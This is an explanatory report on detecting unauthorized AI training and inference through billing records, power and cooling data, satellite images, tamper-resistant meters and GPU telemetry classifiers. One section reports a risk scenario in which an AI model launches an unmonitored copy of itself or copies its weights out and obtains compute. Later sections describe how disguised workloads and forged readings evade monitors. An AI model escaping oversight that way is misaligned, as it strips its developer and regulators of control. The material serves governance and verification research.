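# Detecting unauthorized large-scale AI workloads through power, telemetry and workload classification

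## Which AI workloads count as unauthorized, and who could notice them

An AI workload is a computing job that trains or runs an AI model. The largest workloads use thousands of accelerators at once. Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, most often graphics processing units (GPUs). A job of that size draws a lot of power, gives off heat, moves data between machines and is usually billed to someone. Researchers and regulators have proposed using these traces to detect workloads that nobody authorized.

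A workload is unauthorized if the hardware's owner, the customer paying for it, or an applicable rule has not permitted it, whether or not it is harmful. A student's innocent experiment is unauthorized if it runs on a stolen cloud account, but a developer with all the required approvals is authorized to train even a risky model.

Efforts to monitor AI focus on hardware because the other inputs are so hard to track. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that authorities can count and withhold. This argument applies only to large workloads, and the paper recommends excluding small-scale computing from oversight.

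### What accelerators do during training and inference

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training is computation that changes the weights, and inference is computation that runs the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

Training repeats one step thousands or millions of times. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, divide the step into three phases:

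- **Forward pass:** the model processes a batch of examples and produces predictions, which the training program scores for error.
- **Backward pass:** the program works back through the model from that score and calculates, for every weight, how the error would change if the weight moved slightly. The result is the gradient.
- **Optimizer update:** the program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In the simplest version the new weight is *w* − *ηg*, where *w* is the old weight, *g* its gradient and *η* a small constant.

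Inference needs only the forward pass. A language model processes the prompt and then generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, without changing its weights.

Training's two extra phases, the backward pass and the optimizer update, leave physical evidence. A backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of a forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*), so learning from a passage of text takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, and clever software does not remove that extra work. The chip's power draw dips during the optimizer update, probably because memory speed limits that phase. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update, more than anything else, made training recognizable in the current flowing to a single GPU.

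Training on many accelerators adds another pattern, in which all the chips repeatedly wait for the slowest. No single chip could train a leading model in a reasonable time, so developers divide each batch of examples among thousands of them. Each chip computes a gradient from only its own share. If each chip updated its weights from that gradient alone, the copies of the model would drift apart. To prevent this, the chips pool their gradients before each update, and they can't finish pooling until the slowest chip has computed its gradient.

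The whole cluster therefore alternates between computing and communicating. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes how power draw rises during computing and falls during communication, about once a second, a rhythm called the iteration cadence. The paper's data center model sets this cadence between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second for large training runs and lets it drift, because one overheating GPU or congested network link slows the entire run.

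Inference has no such shared rhythm, because serving software adds and removes users' requests at every step, so the work keeps changing, and separate copies of a model don't need to wait for one another. Still, the cadence is evidence of a periodic schedule and only indirectly of training. Kimpson and colleagues note that other loads with a similar cycle would trigger the same detector.

### Compute thresholds and Executive Order 14110

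A rule about large training runs has to define "large". One way is to set a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations above which some duty applies. The standard historical example is US Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023.

A 2023 executive order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing the most capable models. Until the Secretary set more detailed conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report their training activities, who held the weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to elicit dangerous behavior. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report its existence and location. The order also called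 for regulations requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs.

A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real clusters fall well short of their maximum. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators 90 days at 34% utilization. The estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the utilization and the time. With a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second per chip, the product is nearer 1.6 × 10^26, so a somewhat smaller cluster looks sufficient.

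Under the order, a company could train a model of any size, provided that it reported any run above the threshold. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but researchers still use its threshold as a worked example.

### Four cases

Suppose that in 2024 a company rented 60,000 accelerators, told the cloud provider that it would serve a chatbot, and instead trained a model past 10^26 operations without reporting it to the government. The company is a tenant, meaning a customer who rents computing, and it has deceived both the government and the provider. The provider is the operator, which runs the data center and controls the hardware. Rahman and Tajdari point out that such a tenant controls its own programs but not the host operating system or the machines underneath. The provider is therefore well placed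 to notice. Heim and colleagues found that providers already have billing records and readings of power and network use, none of which require opening the customer's code or data. But a tenant might split the job among several providers so that each sees only a fragment.

A provider is a less reliable observer when it has a stake in the outcome. Some leading AI firms run their own data centers or have exclusive partnerships with companies that do, so the party best able to notice an unauthorized workload may have a reason to conceal it.

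An operator may hide training from a verifier, such as a regulator or treaty inspector, who checks what the hardware does. For example, an agreement might allow a data center to perform only inference, and the operator might declare only inference while training a model on some of the chips. The operator controls all the software, so it could forge the chips' own readings or replay old ones. The verifier therefore needs sensors outside the operator's control, chips with tamper-resistant reporting, or human sources such as whistleblowers.

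*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) treats this opponent as a "covert adversary", one that will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. On that assumption, imperfect monitoring is useful if it makes discovery likely enough to deter cheating.

A thief has no agreement with anyone to use the machines. Someone might steal a laboratory's cloud password and run a model on its account, or break into a company's servers and use their GPUs. The owner or provider still physically controls the machines, while the thief controls whatever software the break-in gave access to. The account holder may notice an unusually high bill, the owner may notice that machines are busy when they should be idle, and the provider may notice logins from an unfamiliar place.

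The closest precedent is cryptojacking, the use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency without permission. Rahman and Tajdari cite 2019 work by Gangwal and colleagues, who used processors' built-in performance counters to detect covert mining. Gangwal's team predicted that miners might evade detection by limiting their activity, which would reduce their profit. Victims of cryptojacking have an advantage over a treaty inspector because they know what their own machines should be doing and want the intruder found.

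In the remaining case, an AI system acts without permission. Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes two versions of this case. In the first, the model starts a lasting copy of itself inside Anthropic's systems, with weakened safeguards and no monitoring. The copy might have its own accelerators or work through privileged access to the company's model service. In the second, the model copies its weights to an outside server, then buys or steals computing power.

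Anthropic found no consistent goals in Mythos Preview that would motivate such conduct, but considered it somewhat plausible that the model would launch an internal copy for a mundane reason, such as getting around a permission or usage limit on a task.

When the copy runs internally, the developer is the party being deceived, but it also controls the computing and is best able to notice. Anthropic reports that many of its staff do work that could lead them to spot unwanted accelerator use, because accelerator capacity is so valuable, and that a moderate number could spot large volumes of unwanted privileged traffic. It rates this monitoring as only a weak safeguard, even though a developer can inspect its own cluster far more freely than any regulator could. A likely reason is that a busy cluster already runs many jobs of the same kind.

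Once the weights are outside the developer's systems, the developer can no longer see the workloads that use them. If those workloads run on rented hardware, the company renting it out could notice unusual activity. Shavit observes that copied weights can run on consumer GPUs, which data-center monitoring would not cover.

### From a treaty proposal to laboratory tests

Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang with being among the first to point out, in 2018, that computing power could matter for governing AI. Shavit's March 2023 paper developed this idea into a verification scheme. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Developers would keep a transcript of each training run, and inspectors would check, for a random sample of chips, that the training it described could have produced the snapshot. Governments would track chips through the supply chain so that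 nobody could build up a hidden stock.

Shavit modeled this approach on nuclear inspection, where the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or for bombs. Shavit acknowledged that many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features.

A year later, Heim and colleagues proposed a less demanding approach that starts from the records cloud providers already keep. They judged that workload classification, which means inferring what kind of job is running without reading its code or data, was likely feasible for large-scale training and inference. But the supporting experiments did not closely match real conditions, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few hardware configurations. Heim and colleagues also warned that customers who disguised their work would make classification harder.

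Tests against deliberately disguised workloads followed in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari used telemetry, the automatic readings that hardware produces, from nine GPU models. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single GPU. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power meter of an entire data center. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compared a GPU's current with recordings of the work its operator had declared. None of these experiments monitored a data center serving customers.

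### A workload's class and its authorization

Heim and colleagues separate a workload's class, such as training or inference, from its magnitude, the amount of computation it consumes. A detector can estimate both, but neither shows whether the workload was authorized. Under Executive Order 14110, for example, two companies could have carried out identical training runs of 2 × 10^26 operations with the same power readings, and only the company that failed to report its run would have broken the rule. Shavit similarly notes that training a beneficial model and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

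Detecting an unauthorized workload means comparing a physical signal with a separate record of what is permitted. That record is the regulator's file of reports for the tenant, and the agreement and declaration of work for the operator under inspection. An owner who suspects theft should have a list of legitimate jobs and users, and a developer worried about its own AI agents needs to know which person approved each job on the cluster. If the record is poor, detection can fail even with an excellent sensor.

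How much the record matters depends on the rule. If an agreement bans all training on certain chips, identifying a workload as training is nearly enough to identify a violation, which helps explain why the 2026 experiments focus on telling training from inference. Kimpson's method relies more on the record because it learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything that differs. It needs no examples of forbidden work, but it does need an honest recording of permitted work.

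Unauthorized inference is harder to notice because most of the surrounding machines may be running legitimate inference. If an AI agent starts an extra copy of a model on a cluster already serving that model to customers, the copy performs the same forward passes on the same type of chip, and its power draw may look exactly like that of its neighbors. A model that has escaped its developer could also rent accelerators with money it has earned. The provider would see a customer in good standing who runs inference and pays its invoices, and would have no record that the developer hadn't permitted the model to run there.

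## Choosing what to measure, from invoices to heat

The records cloud providers already keep are the easiest place to start. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that the providers often also collected readings from individual machines to improve their services. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates monitoring through providers' records as deployable today, but those records do not cover machines that a company runs for itself.

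Heim and colleagues grouped provider data by what it can verify, whether providers already collect it and whether a customer could falsify it. If the operator might also cheat, and the list takes in job logs and physical sensors, the signals run from coarsest to finest as follows:

| Signal | What it can show | Who collects it now | Typical update | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Name, payment details, login times and addresses | Provider | At sign-up and each login | Customer or operator |
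| Billing records | Type and number of accelerators rented, and for how long | Provider | Hourly or faster; invoices monthly | Operator; customers hardly at all |
| Job-scheduler logs | Which account ran which job on which machines | Whoever manages the cluster | When a job starts or ends | Anyone with administrator access, including an intruder |
| Network traffic | Data passing between machines and to the internet | Provider | Seconds to minutes | Operator; a customer can alter the traffic, usually at a cost in speed |
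| Cooling load | Heat from a room or building | Operator | Minutes | Operator |
| Facility and rack power | Electricity used by a building or a rack | Operator; the utility also meters the building | Seconds to minutes | Operator, though less easily at the utility's meter |
| Accelerator counters | Each chip's utilization, memory traffic, temperature and power | Some providers | About a second | Anyone who controls the host computer |
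| Current at the chip | Changes in electrical load within one training step | Researchers, in laboratories | Thousands of times a second or more | Someone able to alter the hardware or sensor |

Heim and colleagues also list a customer's code, data and training settings. Access to these would let a provider answer most questions about a workload, but services are typically designed so that providers cannot inspect them.

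Coarse records are good for ruling customers out. A customer's total computation cannot exceed the number of accelerators rented multiplied by their peak speed and the hours of access. A customer who rents 100 H100s for 30 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^23 operations, so the provider knows from the invoice alone that this customer did not train a model past 10^26 operations on those machines.

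More detailed signals help with the remaining accounts. Heim and colleagues expected a leading training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of accelerators working at a fairly constant rate, with little traffic to or from the internet. A busy chatbot exchanges data with its users all day. Accelerator counters add detail about each chip, and classifiers trained on such readings have accurately distinguished types of workload that nobody was disguising.

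### Reconciling recorded jobs with measured use

In reconciliation, an investigator lists the jobs recorded over some period, works out how much hardware time or electricity they should have needed, and compares that with metered use. Any use beyond what those jobs needed may come from an unauthorized workload, and a job recorded on machines that drew almost no power may have been falsely declared.

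A cluster running 10,000 accelerators at 700 W each draws 7 MW. If someone runs another 100 without permission, the draw rises by 70 kW, or 1%.

Power draw in ordinary training varies by more than that. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. While it trained a language model, its median draw was 7.92 kW and its highest was 8.42 kW, about 6% more. When the team trained an image classifier on batches of 4,096 images instead of 512, the median rose by a third, from 4.68 to 6.26 kW. Fluctuations in separate servers partly cancel across a large cluster, but a change in a shared training job or in the weather affects all the servers at once. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite Meta's observation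 that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

Rack meters would give a much clearer reading. Brookhaven puts five of these servers in a rack, so 100 accelerators would fill two and a half racks. The server drew 1.86 kW when idle, so a full rack would draw about 9 kW. Once training began, that would more than quadruple to about 40 kW, while the facility's total would rise by 1%.

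The investigator would then check the scheduler. If it lists those racks as idle, somebody is using them outside the scheduler. If it lists a job, the account logs show who submitted it, and the investigator can ask whether anyone approved it. The racks would stand out less if an unauthorized job shared machines with permitted work.

A hidden job of this size could matter because it could reach the 2023 executive order's threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which was 10^23 operations. At the 34% utilization that Heim and colleagues assumed for a large run, 100 H100s would take about 34 days to perform that many.

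A treaty inspector might reconcile arithmetic operations instead of jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting. The operator shows what its chips did, and the inspector subtracts that work from what the chips could have done. The remainder must be too small for a forbidden training run. One difficulty is that training programs often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, so an operator might honestly declare a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25.

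Baker and colleagues propose estimating the operations actually performed from power:

operations = ∫ *P*(*t*) *e*(*t*) d*t*

Here *P* is the chips' power draw in watts and *e* is the number of operations they perform per joule. But *e* varies with the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data are stored and the chip's voltage. The operator controls these factors, and a power meter doesn't show them.

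Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work this uncertainty allows. They express it as a fraction, β, of the operations the machines could perform in the period if they did nothing but the declared kind of work. Considering energy alone, the limit is:

β = *h*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)/*r*₀ + Δ*E*/(*r*₀*C*)

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work occupies, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the least and most energy one declared operation might take, and *r*₀ is the least energy a hidden operation might take. Δ*E* is the uncertainty about overheads such as fans and idle chips, and *C* is the machines' capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the remaining machine time, so the final bound is the smaller of the two limits.

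On Nvidia A100 GPUs the worst-case bound was 1.16, so the energy total could not rule out hidden work larger than the machines' entire declared capacity. The bound can exceed 1 because chips process some number formats faster than others. It assumes every uncertain quantity takes its worst value at once, which may be impossible on real hardware, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy still hid at least 0.41. The bound fell to 0.059 under the strictest conditions, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work at an observed operating point. The 100 accelerators in the example come to about 0.01, so they would escape even that check.

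These results concern total energy and assume a perfect meter. The timing of rises and falls in power gives more information, and Kimpson and colleagues sampled power 20 times a second in their simulated facility.

### Why heat is a slow signal

Nearly all the electricity computers use turns into heat, so the cooling load follows the power draw after a delay. Suppose the 7 MW cluster's cooling loop holds 100 tonnes of water. Warming that water by 1 °C takes about 420 MJ, which the cluster gives off in a minute. The extra 70 kW from 100 accelerators would take 100 minutes to supply the same heat. A change that lasts a second, like one cycle of a training run, would move the water's temperature by less than 0.02 °C.

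Cooling also mixes the heat of many machines and, by design, keeps it from warming the room. At Brookhaven, a heat exchanger in the rack's rear door, supplied with water at 15.5 °C, held the surrounding air at 23.8 °C. In such a system, the load shows up mainly in how hard the pumps, fans and chillers work, but they also work harder on hot days.

Heat is more useful for checking other meters, because an operator who bypasses the electricity meter still has to get rid of the heat. Baker and colleagues warn that a site might have hidden power cables or unmetered backup generators, and suggest comparing its power readings with its cooling equipment and heat output.

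### Finding a data center that nobody declared

All of these methods require the investigator to know where the machines are. If a site is undeclared, the investigator has to find it from outside, and cooling is again a good place to start. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that large data centers need enormous chillers, which are hard to hide from satellites.

Epoch AI, a research organization, maintains a public database of such sites. According to its *Methodology*, analysts find candidates through news reports, satellite images and earlier research. They then study commercial satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and use models to estimate each site's power and computing capacity. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimated 237 MW for the computing equipment at one Google site in Nebraska, equivalent to about 199,000 H100s. The estimate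 is based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment's power, regulatory filings, and data on chip availability and efficiency.

Paper records can expose a site before it is running. A developer usually needs construction permits and a grid connection, and the utility then has a record of the electricity supplied, although privacy law may limit who can use that record. Generating power on site leaves records too. TechSpot reports that Epoch assessed Meta's data center in New Albany, Ohio, using land-use maps, permits for natural gas turbines and images of cooling equipment, and put it at roughly 691 MW.

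These successes involve companies that were not trying to hide. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, because a state could build underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of facility. It could also spread training over many small sites. But concealment would involve more contractors, and so more potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest combining images with suppliers' records and inspections of suspect sites.

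Chillers and permits indicate how much computing a site could support, and thermal images might show how much of it is running. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images taken from space, released a 3.5 m resolution image of a bitcoin-mining center in Rockdale, Texas. In *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, SatVu said that the heat from chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the site were active. But the image cannot distinguish bitcoin mining from AI training, because both turn electricity into heat.

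Free public images are much coarser. HAQAST (2025), a NASA applied-science team, explored using the Landsat 8 satellite to assess data center temperatures, with a site in Atlanta as its example. A later study of solar panels by HAQAST (2026) lists the limits of Landsat's thermal sensor, including its 100 m resolution and its overpass time of 10:12 a.m. local time. One reading at that resolution covers a hectare, about 800 times the area of one in SatVu's image, and could blend a data center with its parking lot. The satellite returns only every 16 days.

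Neither project establishes how accurately heat indicates computing load. SatVu's image was a commercial demonstration, and HAQAST's work was exploratory. A proper test would compare thermal images with metered loads in different weather. Until someone publishes one, a warm roof can justify investigating a site but is a poor basis for estimating how many megawatts it uses.

### When the operator reports its own readings

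Even after finding the site, an investigator may be unable to trust its instruments, because the operator controls the software that reports the accelerator counters. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the H100 has no tamper-proof log. Rack meters have the same weakness if the operator's software collects their readings, as it does at Brookhaven.

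Monfared and colleagues tried asking the chip to do something and timing the answer. If another workload is competing for the same hardware, the answer should come late. They built four probes:

- A search puzzle makes the GPU try many inputs in parallel until one produces an acceptable result. Finding it takes a random amount of time, so the challenger needs many samples.
- A sequential puzzle requires a long chain of calculations, each dependent on the one before. Its timing is more predictable, and it responds to competition for the GPU's general-purpose units.
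- A matrix puzzle uses the tensor cores, the specialized units that do most of the arithmetic in AI.
- A memory test checks whether a large block of random data is still in the GPU's own memory.

For the memory test, the researchers stored 60 GB of random data on an H100, which has 80 GB of memory. At unpredictable moments, the challenger sent a new random number, and the GPU had to combine it with the stored data and return the result. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead. When the researchers also ran a 72-billion-parameter language model, it took up so much memory that some of the data had to move off the GPU, which caused a detectable delay.

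A late answer indicates that something else is using the chip, but not what the workload is or whether anyone authorized it. Monfared and colleagues set no formal alarm thresholds and did not measure false-alarm or miss rates. They also state that the probes are not cryptographic proof of correct execution. The probes run on the suspect's own hardware. A numerical fingerprint can show which model of GPU answered, but another GPU of the same model could answer in place of the one being tested.

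The three puzzle probes run continuously, draw extra power and slow down permitted work. The memory test barely affects speed, but in this experiment it reserved three-quarters of the GPU's memory. It would therefore suit chips that are supposed to be idle or running small models better than chips already serving a large model.

### Arguments over tamper-resistant meters

Another option is to build meters that the owner cannot alter. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible design. Each chip holds a secret digital key, and the verifier receives a matching public key in advance. A protected part of the chip counts something related to computation, such as clock cycles, and signs the total with the secret key. The verifier uses the public key to check the signature, which would no longer match if anyone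 had changed the total on the way.

Such a meter could report how much a chip had computed without exposing the model or its training data. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip reporting could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, because anyone using an outside sensor has to infer what the chip did. Ansari cites a design whose circuitry would take up less than 1% of an H100, with 10,000 security blocks per chip and fewer than 40,000 transistors in each block.

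A valid signature shows which chip sent a reading, but not whether the meter was accurate or the owner reported every chip. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want verifiers to know which chips make up a cluster, since an operator could otherwise report selectively. They also note that chip security has historically protected users from outsiders, whereas here the attacker may be the user, who has physical access to the chip.

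The record of secure hardware gives reason to doubt its security. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

O'Gara and colleagues discuss enclosures that erase keys or disable a chip when they detect tampering, and warn that even rare errors could disrupt a large cluster. If each of 10,000 enclosures gave one false alert every ten years, the cluster would have nearly three a day. Each enclosure must also let out hundreds of watts of heat and allow technicians to replace failed parts.

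Ansari also cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to deploy widely enough. Meanwhile, manufacturers would keep selling chips without them.

Owners may object to the meters even if the meters work. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which would have let government agencies listen to encrypted calls. It was never widely used, partly because of concerns about privacy and security flaws. O'Gara and colleagues propose limiting meters to the most powerful AI hardware, disclosing as little as possible and making sure owners know what the chips report.

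Separate sensors would avoid some of these problems. Inspectors could add them to existing chips and choose simple designs that both sides had examined. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends combining independent signals so that a cheat would have to falsify all of them, and notes that power is hard to fake without physical changes. However, precise monitoring might require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. Baker and colleagues consider separate sensors best suited to agreements that can tolerate a modest amount of undeclared computing. The later A100 measurements suggest that if the sensors report only total energy, a large amount could go undetected unless inspectors also re-run some of the declared work.

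The right choice depends on who might be cheating. Ansari suggests adapting the counters in today's chips for domestic rules, where providers are likely to cooperate, and developing tamper-proof enclosures for cases that need stronger assurance.

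## Classifying workloads from accelerator telemetry

Even a tamper-proof meter reports only quantities such as watts, degrees and megabytes, so an investigator has to infer from them whether a chip is training a model. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari reported a large test of this kind of inference. They built a classifier, then spent five rounds trying to fool it and retraining it on the attempts that succeeded.

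### Building the classifier

Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters once a second through Nvidia's standard management software. They measure how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Reading the counters does not measurably slow the workload.

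The dataset contains 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-center chip. The GPUs trained a model in 867 runs, and the researchers disguised the training in 421 of those. Another 352 runs were inference. The remaining 185 included scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle machines.

One second of readings gives little information about the kind of work, so the software cuts each recording into 30-second windows, with a new window starting every 15 seconds. It summarizes each window in 166 numbers, called features. Of these, 117 are ordinary statistics, such as the average and spread of each counter. Another 15 help reveal repeating patterns by measuring how closely a counter's readings match those from 1 to 20 seconds earlier. Others measure how steadily memory use grows or how often the GPU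 goes idle.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of GPU power recordings, shows some of the patterns such features can detect. During fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), power dropped sharply each time the program paused to save a copy of the weights. Continuous inference had no such drops, but its power rose and fell as the model alternated between reading prompts and writing replies. However, readings taken once a second cannot follow a cycle shorter than two seconds, so they cannot properly capture the once-a-second cycle of a large training run.

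The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees. A decision tree labels each window through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, such as whether memory use rose by more than a certain amount. The learning program chooses the questions that best separate examples with known labels. A single tree tends to fit the quirks of its examples, so a random forest combines many trees (400 in this case). Each tree learns from a different random sample of windows, and each question can draw on only a few randomly chosen features.

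The trees' combined vote estimates the probability that the window contains training. A regulator worried about missing a run can set the alarm to trigger at a low probability, while a cloud provider that doesn't want to bother honest customers can set it high.

A simpler method that adds up a weighted score for each feature reached 89.8% accuracy on the same data, compared with 98.2% for the forest. The gap suggests that much of the evidence is in combinations of features.

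For deployment, Rahman and Tajdari split the decision in two. One forest uses every feature to detect whether a window contains AI work. A second forest separates training from inference without using absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed. Those levels differ from chip to chip, and an evader could imitate them.

A fair test needs data the classifier was not trained on. Consecutive windows from a run share half their readings, and even windows minutes apart come from the same program on the same chip. If a run's windows were split between the training and test data, the classifier could score well merely by recognizing the run. Rahman and Tajdari therefore kept each run's windows together. They divided the runs into five groups, trained the classifier on four, tested it on the fifth, and rotated until every group had been the test set.

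This precaution still leaves the test fairly easy. The dataset has about nine runs of each distinct workload, so most test runs probably had near-duplicates in the training data. Gargiulo and Kulp were stricter with their own recordings, keeping all those from the same AI model on the same side of the train-test split.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar workloads

When Rahman and Tajdari pooled all nine GPU models, the classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the windows that contained training (its recall) and 3.06% of those that did not (its false-alarm rate). Across thousands of chips, that rate would quickly produce many false alarms. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the accuracy.

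The paper presents these as results for undisguised work, but the pool contained 1,396 runs and the dataset has only 983 undisguised ones. At least 413 runs in the pool must therefore have been disguised, and the classifier had usually been trained on similar disguised runs.

Other tests held back something more than individual runs:

| What was new to the classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Individual runs, all GPU models pooled | 98.2% accuracy; 98.9% detection; 3.06% false alarms |
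| An undisguised workload | 97.6% average accuracy |
| A GPU model | 100% accuracy on eight models; 99.4% or 99.8% on the B200 |
| A disguise (18 families) | 95.2% average detection; lowest 59.1% |
| A disguise designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier (2 families) | 87.4% and 42.6% detection |
| A disguise spread over several GPUs (4 of the 18 families) | 99.6–100% detection |

The GPU test is encouraging because a regulator could not collect examples from every chip on the market. But the classifier needed varied training data. Its accuracy on other data-center GPUs was consistently above 90% when it was trained on a single data-center GPU model, but its accuracy on data-center GPUs often fell below 50% when it was trained on a single consumer model. Many of the same programs also probably ran on both the training and test chips, and every chip came from Nvidia.

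The 95.2% figure gives each family of disguises equal weight, but an evader needs only one disguise that works. Three of the 18 families had detection rates below 90%. Every run in these families is a training run, so the figures don't measure false alarms.

After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected that disguise every time. A regulator would therefore need someone to supply examples, either by catching an evader or by inventing the same disguise first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged in 2024 that classifying chips by measures such as power would probably be difficult against a state. It suggested temporary access to the operator's code as one way to get correctly labeled examples.

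In the fifth round, the evader could inspect the classifier from the fourth, and that classifier's detection rate fell as low as 6%. Rahman and Tajdari then retrained it on other disguises from the fifth round, after which it detected 87.4% of one family and 42.6% of the other. The paper's headline range of 43–87% comes from these two averages, which apply to an evader who knows the previous classifier but not the retrained one. Someone who obtained the current classifier could evade detection much more often until the next update.

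These measures are easy to confuse. The average for unfamiliar disguises was 95.2%, or 92.2% with the fifth-round families included, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite it as 98.2%.

All the rates are per window. A training run that lasts for days produces thousands of windows, so a disguised run might still stand out overall even if the classifier misses more than half of its windows. An unusually high share of flagged windows is strong evidence of disguise if false alarms are spread evenly across legitimate workloads. But if most false alarms come from a few legitimate programs, those programs will look just as suspicious as the disguised run.

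Training on several GPUs was the easiest to detect. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the traffic between chips, which an evader also has to disguise. None of the nine counters measures the direct links between GPUs, so the classifier presumably relied on indirect effects of that traffic on their readings.

Power measurements outside the GPU also revealed some disguises. The researchers compared the GPU's own power readings with those from a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. The computer drew 68–80 W more than the GPU reported with ordinary workloads, but 180–230 W more with four families of disguise, because these kept the CPU busy. A rack meter might detect the same discrepancy in a data center.

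### Earlier classifiers assumed honest users

In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) tested whether power readings could reveal misuse of scientific computers, such as a 2014 case in which researchers mined cryptocurrency on a machine belonging to the US National Science Foundation. They placed one sensor on a rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded 12 benchmark programs 50 times each. Their random forest recognized particular programs with up to 97% precision (the share of its identifications that were correct) and 95% recall.

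One proposed method is to learn the power patterns of familiar programs and investigate anything that deviates from them. This suits a scientific computing center, where 10 to 50 applications often account for 60–80% of the work. A cloud provider has no comparable set of familiar programs because its customers write their own.

In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues repeated the experiment on an IBM server with meters at the wall socket. They reached a combined precision and recall score of 98% for one version of a set of benchmark programs, and 85% for another version that divides the same calculations among processors differently.

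Nobody tried to deceive the classifier in either experiment. Copos and Peisert state that they did not consider users who try to avoid detection, and Köhler and colleagues wanted to schedule jobs to suit the electricity supply. Their scores are most comparable to the 97.6% that Rahman and Tajdari report for undisguised work, though that test was harder because it used programs that were not in the classifier's training data.

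A provider could get more detail from a profiler, a tool programmers use to measure each small piece of a GPU program. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, a 2026 system that uses a profiler to distinguish families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. WAVE adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so an hour's work would take 13 to 54 hours. An inspector might accept that slowdown for a spot check, but a provider could not run WAVE continuously on paying customers' jobs.

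### The argument from energy

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physical constraints give the monitor an advantage, because training requires three times as much computation per token as inference, and that computation uses energy. An evader can redistribute this energy use or reduce it by training less, but cannot eliminate it.

The argument holds per token, and a power meter does not count tokens. The power that goes into computation is roughly

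*P* = *e* × *k* × *n*

where *e* is the energy per operation, *k* the number of operations per token, and *n* the number of tokens per second. Training triples *k*, but a GPU that is already working flat out simply gets through a third as many tokens. By the usual estimate of two operations per weight, a model with 7 billion weights needs 14 billion operations to read a token and 42 billion to learn from one. A GPU performing 420 trillion operations a second could therefore read 30,000 tokens in that second or learn from 10,000, and it might draw the same power either way.

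The variation in *e* that weakens total-energy checks is also a problem here. Kimpson and colleagues found that *e* on an A100 varied by a factor of about 25 across number formats and by a factor of 2 within a single 16-bit format. That much variation makes a threefold difference in *k* hard to detect unless the monitor knows the format and much else about the work.

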